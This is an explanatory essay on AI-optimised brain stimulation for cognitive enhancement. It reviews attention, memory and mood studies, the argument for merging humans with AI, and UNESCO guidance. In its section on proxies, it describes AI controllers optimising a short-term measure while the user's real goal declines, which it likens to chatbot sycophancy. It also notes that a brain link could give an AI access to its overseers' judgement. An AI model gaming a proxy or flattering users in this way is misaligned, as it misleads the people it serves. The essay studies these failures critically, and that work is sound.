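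Their most useful example is someone who gets an implant to stop having an addictive personality. This seems benign if the person wanted the change before having any implant, but it is much harder to judge if an implant already in place produced the wish. A board can help show which is the case by having participants write down their aims before the first session.

Another objection is that enhancement makes achievements less valuable. Gordon and Seth imagine two mathematicians who prove the same result, one of them using a device that boosts cognition. Critics say the one with the device achieved less, because effort is part of what makes an achievement valuable, and Sandel adds that some of the admiration passes to whoever built the device. The reply is that using a tool well also takes skill, so the answer depends largely on how much of the work the device did. The objection matters most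 in contests and examinations, which are meant to compare people, and very little when other people need the result, as patients do in surgery.

I think inequality is the most serious of these worries on almost any moral view, because it also affects people who never use the device. If only rich people can afford an enhancement that works, it may make them richer and able to buy the next one. Defenders of enhancement usually point to mobile phones, which began as luxuries and became cheap. Gordon and Seth answer that not every product spreads this way, and that early users might get so far ahead that later access doesn't close the gap.

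A small calculation shows how. Suppose a device raised the yearly growth of a person's earnings from 2% to 4%. After ten years, that person would earn

$$\left(\frac{1.04}{1.02}\right)^{10} \approx 1.21$$

times as much as an otherwise identical person without it. If everyone then got the device, the gap would stop growing, but the early user would stay 21% ahead. The growth rates are invented, and no existing device has such an effect. Buchanan's reply is to spread useful enhancements quickly, as governments did with literacy, which is a better answer than a ban if the benefit is real. A board cannot organise that, but it can ask what the company intends to charge.

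### Whether the line between treatment and enhancement holds

Some writers want the law to separate treatment from enhancement. Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues want EU legislation to do this and to protect what they call identity integrity, as they write in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* also calls for distinct definitions of medical and non-medical uses. Gordon and Seth expect the separation to be very difficult in practice. Sumner Norman, a founder of the brain-interface start-up Merge Labs, says that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

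People usually distinguish treatment from enhancement by normal function. Treatment brings people back towards what is typical for their age, and enhancement takes them past it. In 1990, the paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost described a case that shows why this distinction is difficult. Two boys will each grow to about 160 centimetres without growth hormone, one because a brain tumour has caused a hormone deficiency and the other because his parents are very short. Only the first boy is ill, but both face the same disadvantage and the same drug might help them both.

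Memory raises the same problem. Suppose two people can each recall only 6 words from a list of 15, one since a head injury and the other for their whole life. A board that relied on the line between restoration and enhancement would allow a device for the first person but not the second, though both forget just as many appointments. The line is even harder to draw with age. An 80-year-old with a typical memory for that age is healthy, so giving back the memory they had at 40 would be enhancement compared with their peers but restoration compared with their younger self.

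The line between treatment and enhancement is also wrong wherever doctors are wrong about what counts as an illness. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, so a device meant to remove it would have counted as treatment before then.

Still, the distinction roughly follows some things that do matter. One is how much a person stands to gain. If a device has a probability p of a benefit worth B and a probability q of a harm worth H, it is worth the risk only if

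$$pB > qH$$

The surgery may be about equally dangerous for a paralysed person and a healthy one. But a way to communicate is worth far more to someone who has none than slightly faster communication is to someone who can already type. A healthy person may also have more to lose if the surgery goes wrong.

Treatment usually has a natural stopping point. Once a patient's tremor has gone, a clinician has no reason to turn up the stimulation current, whereas attention could always be a little better. Patients can also often compare the result with how they felt before they fell ill, while someone who gains a new ability has no earlier experience of it to compare against.

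These concerns can also apply to treatment. A treatment for a mild complaint, for example, may offer little benefit and have no clear end. A board should therefore look more closely at a proposal labelled as enhancement, but should not approve or refuse it because of the label. It should approve a particular use rather than a device in general, since one implant can serve both rehabilitation and computer control. Rules for enhancement should also not delay treatment. Gordon and Seth note that people offered relief from paralysis may understandably find discussion of society-wide risks irrelevant and obstructive.

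### What "optimal" means for a mind

Savulescu's definition avoids the line between treatment and enhancement, but it depends on an account of a good life, which philosophers disagree about. If a good life is a pleasant one, a device should aim to improve mood. If it means getting what one wants, the device should follow the user's wishes, but it may also be able to change those wishes. If some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, electrodes can't measure how much of them a person has.

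The best setting for even a narrow mental capacity depends on what the person is doing and what they care about, so choosing one is partly a choice of values. The fixed attention that suits proofreading is dangerous in a parent watching two toddlers near a road. A very strong memory helps in an examination but may also prolong grief for years.

In the imaginary trial, nobody appears to make that choice because the model supplies the number. But a model can only find the best value of a quantity that someone told it to improve. Let m be the level of attention at which each user does best, and t a single target for all n users. If developers train the model to keep the squared misses as small as possible overall, it settles on the average:

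$$t^* = \arg\min_t \sum_{i=1}^{n}(t-m_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i$$

Suppose nine users do best at 10 and one does best at 20. The target is then the average, 11, which is wrong by 1 for most users and by 9 for the unusual one, even though the model has worked exactly as its developers intended. They can reduce the problem by calibrating the headset to each person, but calibration requires a measure of "doing best", and a measure such as speed on a dull computer task would favour the same kind of mind in everybody.

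Gordon and Seth fear that widespread use could lead to a "mental monoculture". The recordings used for training are unlikely to represent the full range of human minds, and users may adapt their thinking to whatever the device handles well. If each new version of a device moved its users a tenth of the way towards the average, the differences between them would shrink to less than half their original size after seven versions (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Developers who trained each version on those users' recordings would see less variation each time, and would have less reason to allow for what remained.

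Gordon and Seth think it unwise to count on people keeping their own way of thinking when they learn a device's, though they might, just as they keep their old languages when they learn new ones. Someone who studies a language knows what they are taking on, but a device may change their thinking too subtly for them to notice. Losing variety in how people think would be harmful, because there is evidence that groups of people who think differently solve problems better. Gordon and Seth add that people could become both more alike and more unequal if the rich bought devices fitted to their own minds and everyone else had to adapt to a mass-market one.

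One trial will not make a population think alike, so this danger is mostly a matter for regulators. The board can still find out who the 10,000 earlier users were. If they were mostly young office workers, the board has little reason to trust the target for a 60-year-old nurse.

### The argument from keeping pace with AI

Some supporters of brain interfaces think that people have no real alternative to enhancement. Elon Musk, Neuralink's founder, has compared humanity's prospects to those of other primates, which humans pushed into small habitats and zoos after becoming much cleverer. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his long-term aspiration for the company as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Alex Blania, a founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that a device to help people use very capable AI is "equally important as AGI itself" (AGI is AI that matches people across most mental work).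 Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts, more mildly, that fusing people with machines will be one of the breakthroughs people need to keep their grasp on the world.

The most explicit version comes from Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, an online manifesto. Pugnet's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is becoming more capable much faster than people are.
2. People direct it through keyboards and screens, which are too slow for the job. Pugnet calls this the bandwidth problem.
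3. Constraining AI from outside ("alignment-by-control") may work for a few more years but will not last.
4. Only linking human values and intentions directly to the machine ("alignment-by-integration") will last, and people have a brief period in which to set the terms.

A board could fully accept the first step. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports a forecast that many people in the field would no longer find strange. The steps about speed and integration are weaker.

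Musk's own figures show how large the difference in speed is. In remarks that Fortune (2024) reported, Musk said that people communicate at a few bits per second and AI can do so at terabits per second, so that for the AI "it's like talking to a tree". In the same year, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk guessed that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. That would be an astonishing advance, and it would leave

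$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bits per second}}{10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} = 10^{6}$$

The AI would still communicate a million times faster. A person also might not think any faster, because, as Gordon and Seth point out, the speed of thought may have limits that no improvement in the connection can remove.

Oversight usually fails because overseers don't understand what an AI system is doing, or because they approve its requests without reading them. It seldom fails because they can't send commands quickly enough, since a command to stop is only one bit of information. A brain link that let them approve requests faster could make these failures worse. A link that also wrote information into the brain might help them understand the system, but that kind of enhancement has the least evidence behind it, and it would give an AI system access to the judgement that is supposed to check it.

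The argument also has a timing problem. Core Memory describes Merge Labs' plan to read the brain by ultrasound, using proteins that make neural activity easier to detect. Most of this technology does not yet exist in a form that a mainstream medical device could use, and Blania expects the work to take many years. Gordon and Seth report that today's best implants have around 1,000 electrodes, each of which picks up a few neurons. If each picked up three, an implant would record about one in five million of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex. In *The Merge*, a 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine, Vance compares the first Neuralink implant, which lets its owner move a cursor, with the idea of human and machine intelligence becoming one. If AI does overtake people within five years, a link that improves human thinking will very probably come too late to help them keep control.

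In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it expects brain-computer interfaces to rely on AI that works out what a user intends, adapts to each person and copes with sparse, noisy recordings. People using such an interface to control an AI would therefore depend on a second AI to determine what they meant.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a morning in 2027 at Conduit, the company Bashkansky left OpenAI to join, which wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. A headband picks up Bashkansky's vague reactions to some plots. Every ten seconds, a model turns these reactions into written instructions, based partly on its predictions of what Bashkansky might say, and automatically sends them to an AI agent. While making coffee, Bashkansky briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate, and the agent decides to update a plot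 for the lunch.

Bashkansky presents this as a joyful extension of the self, and for relabelling plots it might well be. However, one instruction every ten seconds adds up to 2,880 in an eight-hour day. If the model misread only 1% of them, it would send about 29 instructions a day that nobody intended. Someone would have to find these, and the user is badly placed to do it, having approved none of the 2,880 individually.

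Pugnet also hopes that AI will learn what people value directly from brain recordings, instead of inferring it from what they write and make. This would be valuable if it worked, but a recording contains both the values people stand by and impulses they reject a moment later, and a model would still have to infer which is which.

In *The Merge*, a 2017 essay, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and later a co-founder of Merge Labs, bases his case for merging people with AI more on conflict than on speed. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it would be better for people and AI to become one team. He calls this "probably our best-case scenario". But connecting two parties does not give them the same goals, and people fight wars despite having very similar brains. Altman also counts a close friendship with a chatbot as a possible form of merging, so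 even this argument is not specific to implants.

Altman's essay contains good evidence against its own conclusion. He says the merge has already begun, with phones directing what people do and feeds determining how they feel, and admits he finds the algorithms very hard to resist. If the early stages are like this, closer integration has so far reduced people's control.

Supporters also disagree about what the merge is meant to preserve. Altman contrasted a successful merge with a future in which humanity is merely the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fades away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. The Nation (2026) criticises Altman for not expecting humanity to exist in its current form for long. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (October 2026) reported that Musk is still concerned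 about AI safety but now thinks humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. A person could reasonably want that, but it is a different aim from keeping people in charge.

Better interfaces may eventually help people supervise AI, which seems to be one good reason to fund research on them. The risks to human agency also need study, but *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes direct experiments as infeasible because the technology is too immature and the ethical problems are significant. These research needs do not justify exposing a volunteer to a device that does not yet help people supervise AI. A board should be especially wary of the claim that everyone will have to enhance themselves, because people who believe it may not feel free to refuse. According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million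 to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), investors and entrepreneurs already anticipate that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

### How UNESCO treats enhancement

The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on. It entered into force on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025), but a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

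The Recommendation does not ban enhancement. A guide that UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the UK published in January 2026 describes enhancement as raising mental and physical capacities beyond what is therapeutically necessary, so the approach relies on the distinction between treatment and enhancement despite its difficulties. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, summarises what states should do about it:

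- prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement;
- prohibit enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity;
- issue guidance on which applications are acceptable, which are off limits, and which need strict conditions and oversight.

According to the UNESCO guide, national rules on enhancement should not worsen social inequality or lead to discrimination. Under its firmer protection for children, neurotechnology should not be used to optimise the performance of those who are healthy and have full cognitive function.

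The rule on children is clear enough for a board to apply as written, but the others need considerable interpretation. Philosophers do not agree on what a person's identity is, so a ban on undermining it could cover almost everything or almost nothing. A strict reading of the protection of equal opportunity would rule out any expensive device that worked well. Indirect pressure can arise just because competitors use a device, even if no one is applying pressure. States have to settle these points in their guidance, and until they do, boards will have to decide case by case.

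In an interview with UN News, a UNESCO official took nearly the opposite view to supporters of the merge, warning that the more people surrender to these tools' superiority, the more the tools will take over. People should decide what the tools do and what they are for.

### What the board should ask

A board can ask these questions about any enhancement project. The right-hand column lists answers that should block approval until the applicant can give better ones.

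| Question | Answers that are not good enough |
|---|---|
| What will the device change, in whom and for how long? | "Brain performance"; "anyone who wants an edge" |
| How will the participants themselves be better off? | The gain goes mainly to an employer, or to humanity in the future |
| What evidence is there of a benefit outside the laboratory? | Results from patients, or from a different device |
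| Could sleep, practice or ordinary software do the same? | Nobody has compared them |
| Who chose the target, and whose recordings trained the model? | "The algorithm found the optimum" |
| What might get worse in exchange? | The study measures only the capacity it hopes to raise |
| Can participants stop and return to how they were? | The device switches off, but nobody has checked whether its effects do |
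| If it works, who will be able to get it, and who may feel forced to? | "The market will decide" |
| What result would end the project? | None specified |

For the attention headset, a board could reasonably approve a much shorter trial, perhaps four weeks long, in adults unconnected with the company. It could require the company to let each participant set the target within narrow bounds, to test whether participants still notice unexpected events, and to test them again a month after they stop using the headset. It should refuse a parallel study in healthy schoolchildren. If the company mainly argued that people must enhance their attention to keep up with AI, the board should ask for evidence that the headset would help anyone keep up.

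## Choosing what the AI optimises

A board can approve an attention headset before anyone has decided exactly what its AI controller will optimise. The controller needs a numerical target, but no sensor measures attention directly. Developers therefore choose a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that the AI optimises in place of the goal people care about. The AI then raises the proxy whether or not attention improves.

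### Attention as a score

Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues tested a headset of this kind on healthy adults aged 18 to 35 (*Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention*, 2025). They sent each participant a cap and a tablet by courier. The cap passes a weak, randomly fluctuating current between two electrodes at the front of the head, a technique called transcranial random noise stimulation. According to one theory, a little noise helps faint signals in the brain cross the threshold at which cells respond, while too much masks them.

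At home, participants did an air traffic control task that the US Air Force Research Laboratory uses. Four aircraft appeared on a radar screen, and in about one in nine trials, one had left its safe path and was about to cause a collision. Participants had to press a button on every safe trial and hold back on the dangerous ones, which is hard because pressing becomes a habit. In each stimulation session, they did the task for 20 minutes without current and then for 20 minutes with it.

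The researchers summarised each person's performance as a detection score:

$$A' = \Phi\left(\frac{Z(H)-Z(F)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

H is the share of safe trials on which the person pressed, and F is the share of dangerous trials on which they pressed by mistake. Z converts each share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and Φ converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. Guessing gives 0.5. The quantity the AI tried to raise was the score during stimulation divided by the score at baseline:

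$$S = \frac{A'_{\text{stimulation}}}{A'_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose someone presses on 90% of safe trials throughout, but wrongly presses on 65% of dangerous trials before stimulation and 55% during it. Then

$$A'_{\text{baseline}} \approx 0.737, \qquad A'_{\text{stimulation}} \approx 0.793, \qquad S \approx 1.08$$

The AI would record an 8% improvement, although this person still misses more than half of the collisions. The score also leaves out:

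- mood, including irritability or unusual confidence;
- sleep that night;
- other abilities, such as remembering an instruction or noticing someone at the door;
- effort, since the same score may cost one person far more than another;
- anything that happens after the session.

The researchers also collected information on other effects, which they did not give to the algorithm. They found no significant change in reaction times, and no significant difference in side effects between real and sham stimulation. They gave participants questionnaires on everyday lapses, mind-wandering and rumination, but did not report the answers in this paper.

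A ratio also rises when the baseline is too low. If a neighbour's drilling had lowered someone's baseline from 0.737 to 0.685, and stimulation then had no effect, S would again be about 1.08. To reduce this problem, the researchers averaged each person's baseline over successive sessions.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a current

The AI could choose any current from 0.1 to 1.6 milliamps in steps of 0.1. Trying all 16 settings on every participant would have taken 16 sessions each, with no certainty that the best one stood out from the noise. Bayesian optimisation is a way to find a good setting when every trial is expensive. It uses all the results so far, from everyone, to choose the next trial. The researchers built their version from 290 sessions with 103 people, in these steps:

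1. **Start at random.** In the first 72 sessions, participants received randomly chosen currents, so that the algorithm had something to learn from.
2. **Predict.** A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimated the score S that any current would produce in a person with a given baseline and head circumference. It also estimated how uncertain each prediction was.
3. **Choose.** The algorithm picked the current with the best combination of predicted score and uncertainty.
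4. **Update.** After the session, the algorithm added the new result to the data and refitted the model. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for the remaining 218 sessions.

In the second step, the model lets one result inform another according to how alike the two sessions were. For currents x and x′, and personal characteristics p and p′, it computes the similarity

$$k = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\sigma_x}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(p-p')^2}{\sigma_p}\right)$$

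A session at 0.9 milliamps therefore provides a lot of information about the effect of 1.0 milliamps in a similar person, but very little about the effect of 1.6 milliamps in someone with a much larger head. The constants σ set how quickly the similarity decreases, and the algorithm estimates them from the data.

The third step uses the formula

$$\alpha(x,p) = \mu(x,p) + \kappa\,\sigma(x,p)$$

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how much the algorithm values exploring. Suppose κ is 2. If the model predicts a score of 1.05 for 0.8 milliamps with an uncertainty of 0.01, that current earns 1.07. If it predicts only 1.02 for 1.3 milliamps, but with an uncertainty of 0.04, that current earns 1.10 and wins.

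To do better for later users, the algorithm sometimes stimulates someone's brain with a current that the model predicts will be worse for them. In most engineering problems, a disappointing trial only wastes time or money. The formula also counts uncertainty as a reason to try a current, even though the effect could be bad. The choice of κ is therefore partly an ethical decision, and an ethics board should ask who made it. Capping the current limits the harm from an unexpectedly bad effect. In this study, participants could stop the stimulation at any time but could not change its strength.

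The algorithm found that moderate currents improved performance, while currents that were too weak or too strong could impair it. The effective range depended on the person's baseline, and people with larger heads needed more current. A setting that helps one member of a household could therefore harm another who borrows the headset. Cohen Kadosh and colleagues also warn that an inaccurate baseline could lead the algorithm to choose a harmful current.

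In a computer simulation, the method beat both random search and a version that ignored individual differences, but its advantage shrank as the scores became noisier. That is a concern for a device used at home, where interruptions, boredom and poor sleep all add noise.

### What the sham-controlled test found

The researchers then tested the algorithm on 37 new people, 35 of whom completed all three conditions: a current the algorithm chose for each person, a fixed current of 1.5 milliamps, and a sham. In the sham, the current rose for 30 seconds and then faded, so that it felt like real stimulation. Neither the participants nor the researcher who ran the sessions knew which condition was which.

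Overall, stimulation had no detectable effect (p = 0.77). If it made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 77% of the time. The researchers then split the sample at the median baseline score, 0.725. Among low scorers, the conditions differed (p = 0.003), and the personalised current outperformed both the fixed current and the sham. There was no detectable difference among high scorers (p = 0.58).

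The benefit appeared in half of a small sample, after the overall comparison found nothing, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It is still worth taking seriously, because earlier laboratory work had already suggested that this kind of stimulation helps weaker performers most. Regression to the mean, the tendency of people who score unusually badly once to do better next time, does not easily explain the result either. It would have raised the low scorers' results under sham stimulation too, but high scorers improved more under sham.

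The exclusions are more troubling. The researchers discarded 27.1% of sessions because the person's baseline had varied by more than 20%, making it too unreliable for choosing a current. People with such unstable baselines also had lower baseline scores, so the analysis lost many of the people most like those the researchers say the headset helps. A company selling the headset to people with poor attention would encounter many users with unstable baselines. Cohen Kadosh and colleagues accept that their findings may apply only to people who stay motivated during dull tasks. They had planned to reward good performance, but ethical concerns prevented it.

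The paper argues that stimulation might narrow the gap in mental performance between people, since weaker performers improved and stronger ones did not. That would partly address the worry about inequality, but one task over 20 minutes is weak evidence for the claim.

The researchers' affiliations include the Oxford company Cognite Neurotechnology and Amazon. The UK Ministry of Defence funded the development of the algorithm, and the ministry's own research ethics committee approved the study. Because of the ministry's restrictions, the researchers cannot share the data from the 290 sessions, although they offer the data from the other two experiments on request. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but outsiders cannot retrain the algorithm or check which currents it found harmful. A regulator would most want those checks before a product used the algorithm.

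### Brain signals as targets

A test score is available only after a session ends, so a controller that adjusts stimulation during a task needs a signal that changes with attention from moment to moment. Developers usually look for this signal in brain activity. Lu and Miao describe systems in development that would strengthen a slow frontal brain rhythm whenever the user begins a demanding task.

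*Closed-Loop Transcranial Electrical Neurostimulation for Sustained Attention Enhancement* (Caravati, Barbeni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the approach on ten healthy students. The researchers tested 13 EEG measures and chose the two that best separated concentrating from resting, both of which capture how irregular the signal is. During a 15-minute letter-watching task, software followed the EEG and adjusted the strength and site of a direct current. Mean accuracy was 94.04%, against 90.82% without stimulation, and mean reaction time fell from about 302 to 263 milliseconds. Adaptive stimulation also produced faster responses than a fixed current, but accuracy was not significantly better.

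A signal that distinguishes working from resting may not show how well someone is working. The signal might be very different from its resting level both when a student is absorbed in a task and when they are tense and struggling. If so, a controller that pushed the signal further from its resting level could increase strain as easily as attention.

*Personalized Network‐Guided Neuromodulation Enhances Human Working Memory* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem through its study design. The researchers gave 19 people in a brain scanner magnetic pulses at 5, 10 and 20 per second. For each frequency, a decoder estimated how strongly brain activity resembled that of someone doing a hard memory task rather than an easy one. The researchers labelled each person's highest-scoring frequency "optimal", then tested it over several days on a different memory task. Only the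 optimal frequency improved memory. They also tested processing speed to check whether the gain was specific to memory.

Using a different task matters because improvement on the original one might only show that the system had learned to exploit that task. But the decoder did not produce a reliable result in time for 9 of the 19 people. For them, the researchers chose the frequency that gave the highest share of correct responses, using reaction time to break ties. The study is therefore good evidence for personalising the frequency, but weaker evidence for using a brain signal to choose it.

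### Stimulating when a memory is likely to fail

Some of the strongest evidence that closed-loop stimulation can improve a mental capacity comes from people with epilepsy who have temporary electrodes in their brains. Surgeons implant these to find where seizures start, and some patients volunteer for memory experiments while the electrodes are in place.

In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018), 25 such patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction, and then recalled as many words as they could. Over at least three sessions, a classifier learned which patterns of brain activity came before each patient remembered or forgot a word. In later sessions, the system delivered half a second of stimulation whenever the classifier estimated the probability of recall to be below 0.5.

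Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, raised patients' probability of recalling a word by a relative 15%. These patients had recalled 26.1% of words before any stimulation, so a 15% gain would take them to about 30%, or half a word more from a list of 12. Recall was slightly worse after stimulation at other sites, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The classifier was only modestly accurate. Its score of 0.61 means that, given one word the patient later remembered and one they forgot, it ranked the remembered word higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system must therefore have stimulated during many words that the patient would have remembered anyway, and failed to stimulate during others that the patient then forgot.

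Later work supports the effect and shows that it varies widely between patients. Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed 61 sessions with 50 patients. Closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 12.4% on average, while stimulation at random moments brought no reliable benefit. Patients who started with poor memory gained 21.5%. Those with better memory gained 2.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and some patients got worse.

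The position of the electrodes matters as well as the timing of stimulation. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* found that, in 47 patients, stimulation improved memory when the electrodes lay near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Zhang and colleagues found larger gains where those connections led to regions that people use when they learn words. A controller with a perfect optimisation target could therefore still fail if the surgeon placed the electrode a few millimetres away from a useful pathway.

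In the memory and attention studies, most of the gain went to people who started with low performance. This complicates the choice of target, because the results resemble restoration more than enhancement. An average gain also hides people whom the device harmed, so a trial should report how many participants got worse. The controller should have a rule for stopping when it does not help someone.

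### Gains that cost something else

A controller can also improve the measure it optimises while making a related one worse. *Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans*, by Basu, Yousefi and colleagues, is a clear example. Cognitive control is the ability to hold back an automatic response and choose a better one. The 21 participants, also epilepsy patients with temporary electrodes, saw three digits and had to identify the odd one out while ignoring its position. They were 216 milliseconds slower when the position suggested the wrong answer.

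The researchers split each reaction time into parts:

$$\log(\text{RT}) = x_{\text{base}} + I\,x_{\text{conflict}} + \text{noise}$$

Here x_base is the person's general slowness and x_conflict is the extra slowing on difficult trials. I is 1 on a difficult trial and 0 on an easy one. Stimulating fibres deep in the brain on a random half of trials made people faster without reducing their accuracy. Basu and colleagues describe the effect as nearly identical to the earlier one that Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues (2019) reported in psychiatric patients in *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control*.

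Only three participants had closed-loop stimulation, in which a controller stimulated whenever x_base, the estimate of general slowness, rose above a threshold. At the most effective sites, this reduced general slowness more than the random schedule had. But x_conflict rose significantly, meaning that difficult trials slowed people by relatively more even as they became quicker overall. The controller's target did not include conflict, although performance on difficult trials may be what matters for a driver.

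Random stimulation had lowered both quantities, so the two do not have to move in opposite directions. The study tested only three people for one session each, so it is also unclear how general the trade-off is. Basu and colleagues also suggest that people may normally exert more control than they need because they give too much weight to risk, and that stimulation reduced the excess. A quick digit task would show that reduction as pure gain, because the task has no risks that would justify caution. Two participants who had reported trouble with self-control did feel relief from their usual anxiety. Because performance improved in people with no obvious cognitive impairment, the researchers ask for careful ethical consultation before anyone uses the method outside restricted research.

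The best-known trade-off comes from scalp stimulation in healthy people. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) trained volunteers to use an unfamiliar set of number symbols while stimulating one of two brain areas. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* reports that stimulating one area helped people learn the symbols but made their use of them less automatic, and stimulating the other did the reverse. A company's choice of which area to stimulate would therefore depend on whether it measured only learning or only automatic use. Time reported that the study had 19 participants in three groups, so each group had six or seven people.

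Other laboratories have found similar trade-offs in mental calculation, visual attention and switching between rules. Drugs may involve them too. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* cites evidence of trade-offs between long-term and working memory, and between keeping a memory stable and being able to update it. Some researchers have even called brain stimulation zero-sum, meaning that every gain has a matching loss.

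The evidence does not support a law that strong. *Brain stimulation for treatment and enhancement in children* points out that the evidence comes from tightly controlled laboratory tasks that have little in common with everyday life. In the memory experiments, patients also became more likely to remember neighbouring words that had received no stimulation, which is a gain rather than a matching loss. Still, the evidence does mean that a developer cannot assume other abilities stay the same. The home attention study, whose lead author had helped to discover the trade-off in learning, reported no tests of other abilities.

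### When the proxy improves and the goal declines

Trade-offs can occur with a fixed setting. A system that keeps adapting to its user can drift further from the goal the longer it runs. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this neuroadaptive overfitting: over repeated use, the AI adapts to short-term signs of success, such as less effort or quicker acceptance, at the expense of what the user wants in the long run. The test is whether

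$$\Delta P_{\text{proximal}} > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \Delta G_{\text{durable}} < 0$$

P is the short-term proxy and G is a goal that someone fixed before the AI began to adapt. For example, a robotic glove for stroke rehabilitation might learn to help sooner whenever the patient struggles. The patient then completes more movements per session, so P rises. The glove meets the definition if the clinic chose unaided hand strength as G at the start and that strength falls because the patient no longer has to try.

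The name comes from machine learning, where overfitting means matching the training data too closely to do well on anything new. Nagarajan also compares the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots trained on human ratings to say what pleases people. The definition excludes two similar failures: over-assistance, where a glove always helps too much because it never adapts, and a faulty decoder, where the glove misreads the patient's brain signals.

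Nagarajan suggests telling these apart by keeping the decoded brain signals the same and varying only how much the AI helps. Researchers could increase the assistance step by step to find where the proxy and the goal diverge, then withdraw it to see what the patient can still do. Nagarajan also outlines a gate that would slow the AI down when stakes or uncertainty are high. The paper reports no experiment, and the test has not been tried.

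Neither of the earlier examples quite passes this test. Basu and colleagues' controller improved general speed while the slowing on difficult trials grew, but it used a fixed threshold and nobody had set a goal for that slowing. The home attention algorithm did adapt between sessions, but it had no separate long-term goal, so no decline could be seen. The test's main limitation is therefore that a company can always avoid failing it by not choosing a goal.

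Goals also change for good reasons. Someone who initially wants to choose every word themselves may decide after a month with a speech BCI that they would rather speak faster and let the AI finish sentences. Nagarajan accepts that some users will put speed first, yet a strict reading of the test would count their change of mind as a failure. To avoid this, people should be able to revise the goal at a review where they can explain why, and the AI should be prevented from changing it without their knowledge as it learns.

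### Who may set a target for mood

Choosing a target is hardest when the target is mood, because stimulation also affects the user's ratings. "How Happy Is Too Happy?" (Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, 2012) discusses a case, which Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes in detail.

A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. After he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

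| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

An algorithm instructed to raise well-being and lower anxiety would have chosen 4 volts, where both ratings were the best possible. The patient compared that setting to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which put him near normal. The cost of the battery, $5,000, also had some influence on the choice, because the lower voltage would spare it.

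The next day he asked to be "a little happier" for the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The paper argues that doctors have no duty to exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, and notes that patients do not calibrate their own pacemakers either.

The comparison with a pacemaker is only partly convincing. A cardiologist knows far more than the patient about what a heart rhythm should be, but nobody has comparable expertise in how cheerful another person should feel. Synofzik and his co-authors objected to raising someone's happiness this way because nobody had shown it would benefit the person and the costs were high, not because they thought it inherently wrong. Their objection is a reason to gather evidence, but it doesn't settle who should decide once the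 evidence exists.

Giving the user sole control is also risky. Nautilus also recounts a 1986 case in which a woman with chronic pain could adjust her own stimulator. She found one setting erotic and spent whole days pressing the button, neglecting her family and hygiene, until she had an open sore on her finger. Several times the stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm. A single case with an old device is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows why a user's access to a mood control needs an upper limit.

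Mood can also change when nobody has chosen it as a target. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* reviewed the records of 82 people with DBS and found that stimulation had raised mood abnormally in nine of them (11%), though such episodes rarely amount to mania. An adaptive stimulator that follows beta power would not detect this. A clinician who sets a target for movement must therefore also decide what range of mood is acceptable.

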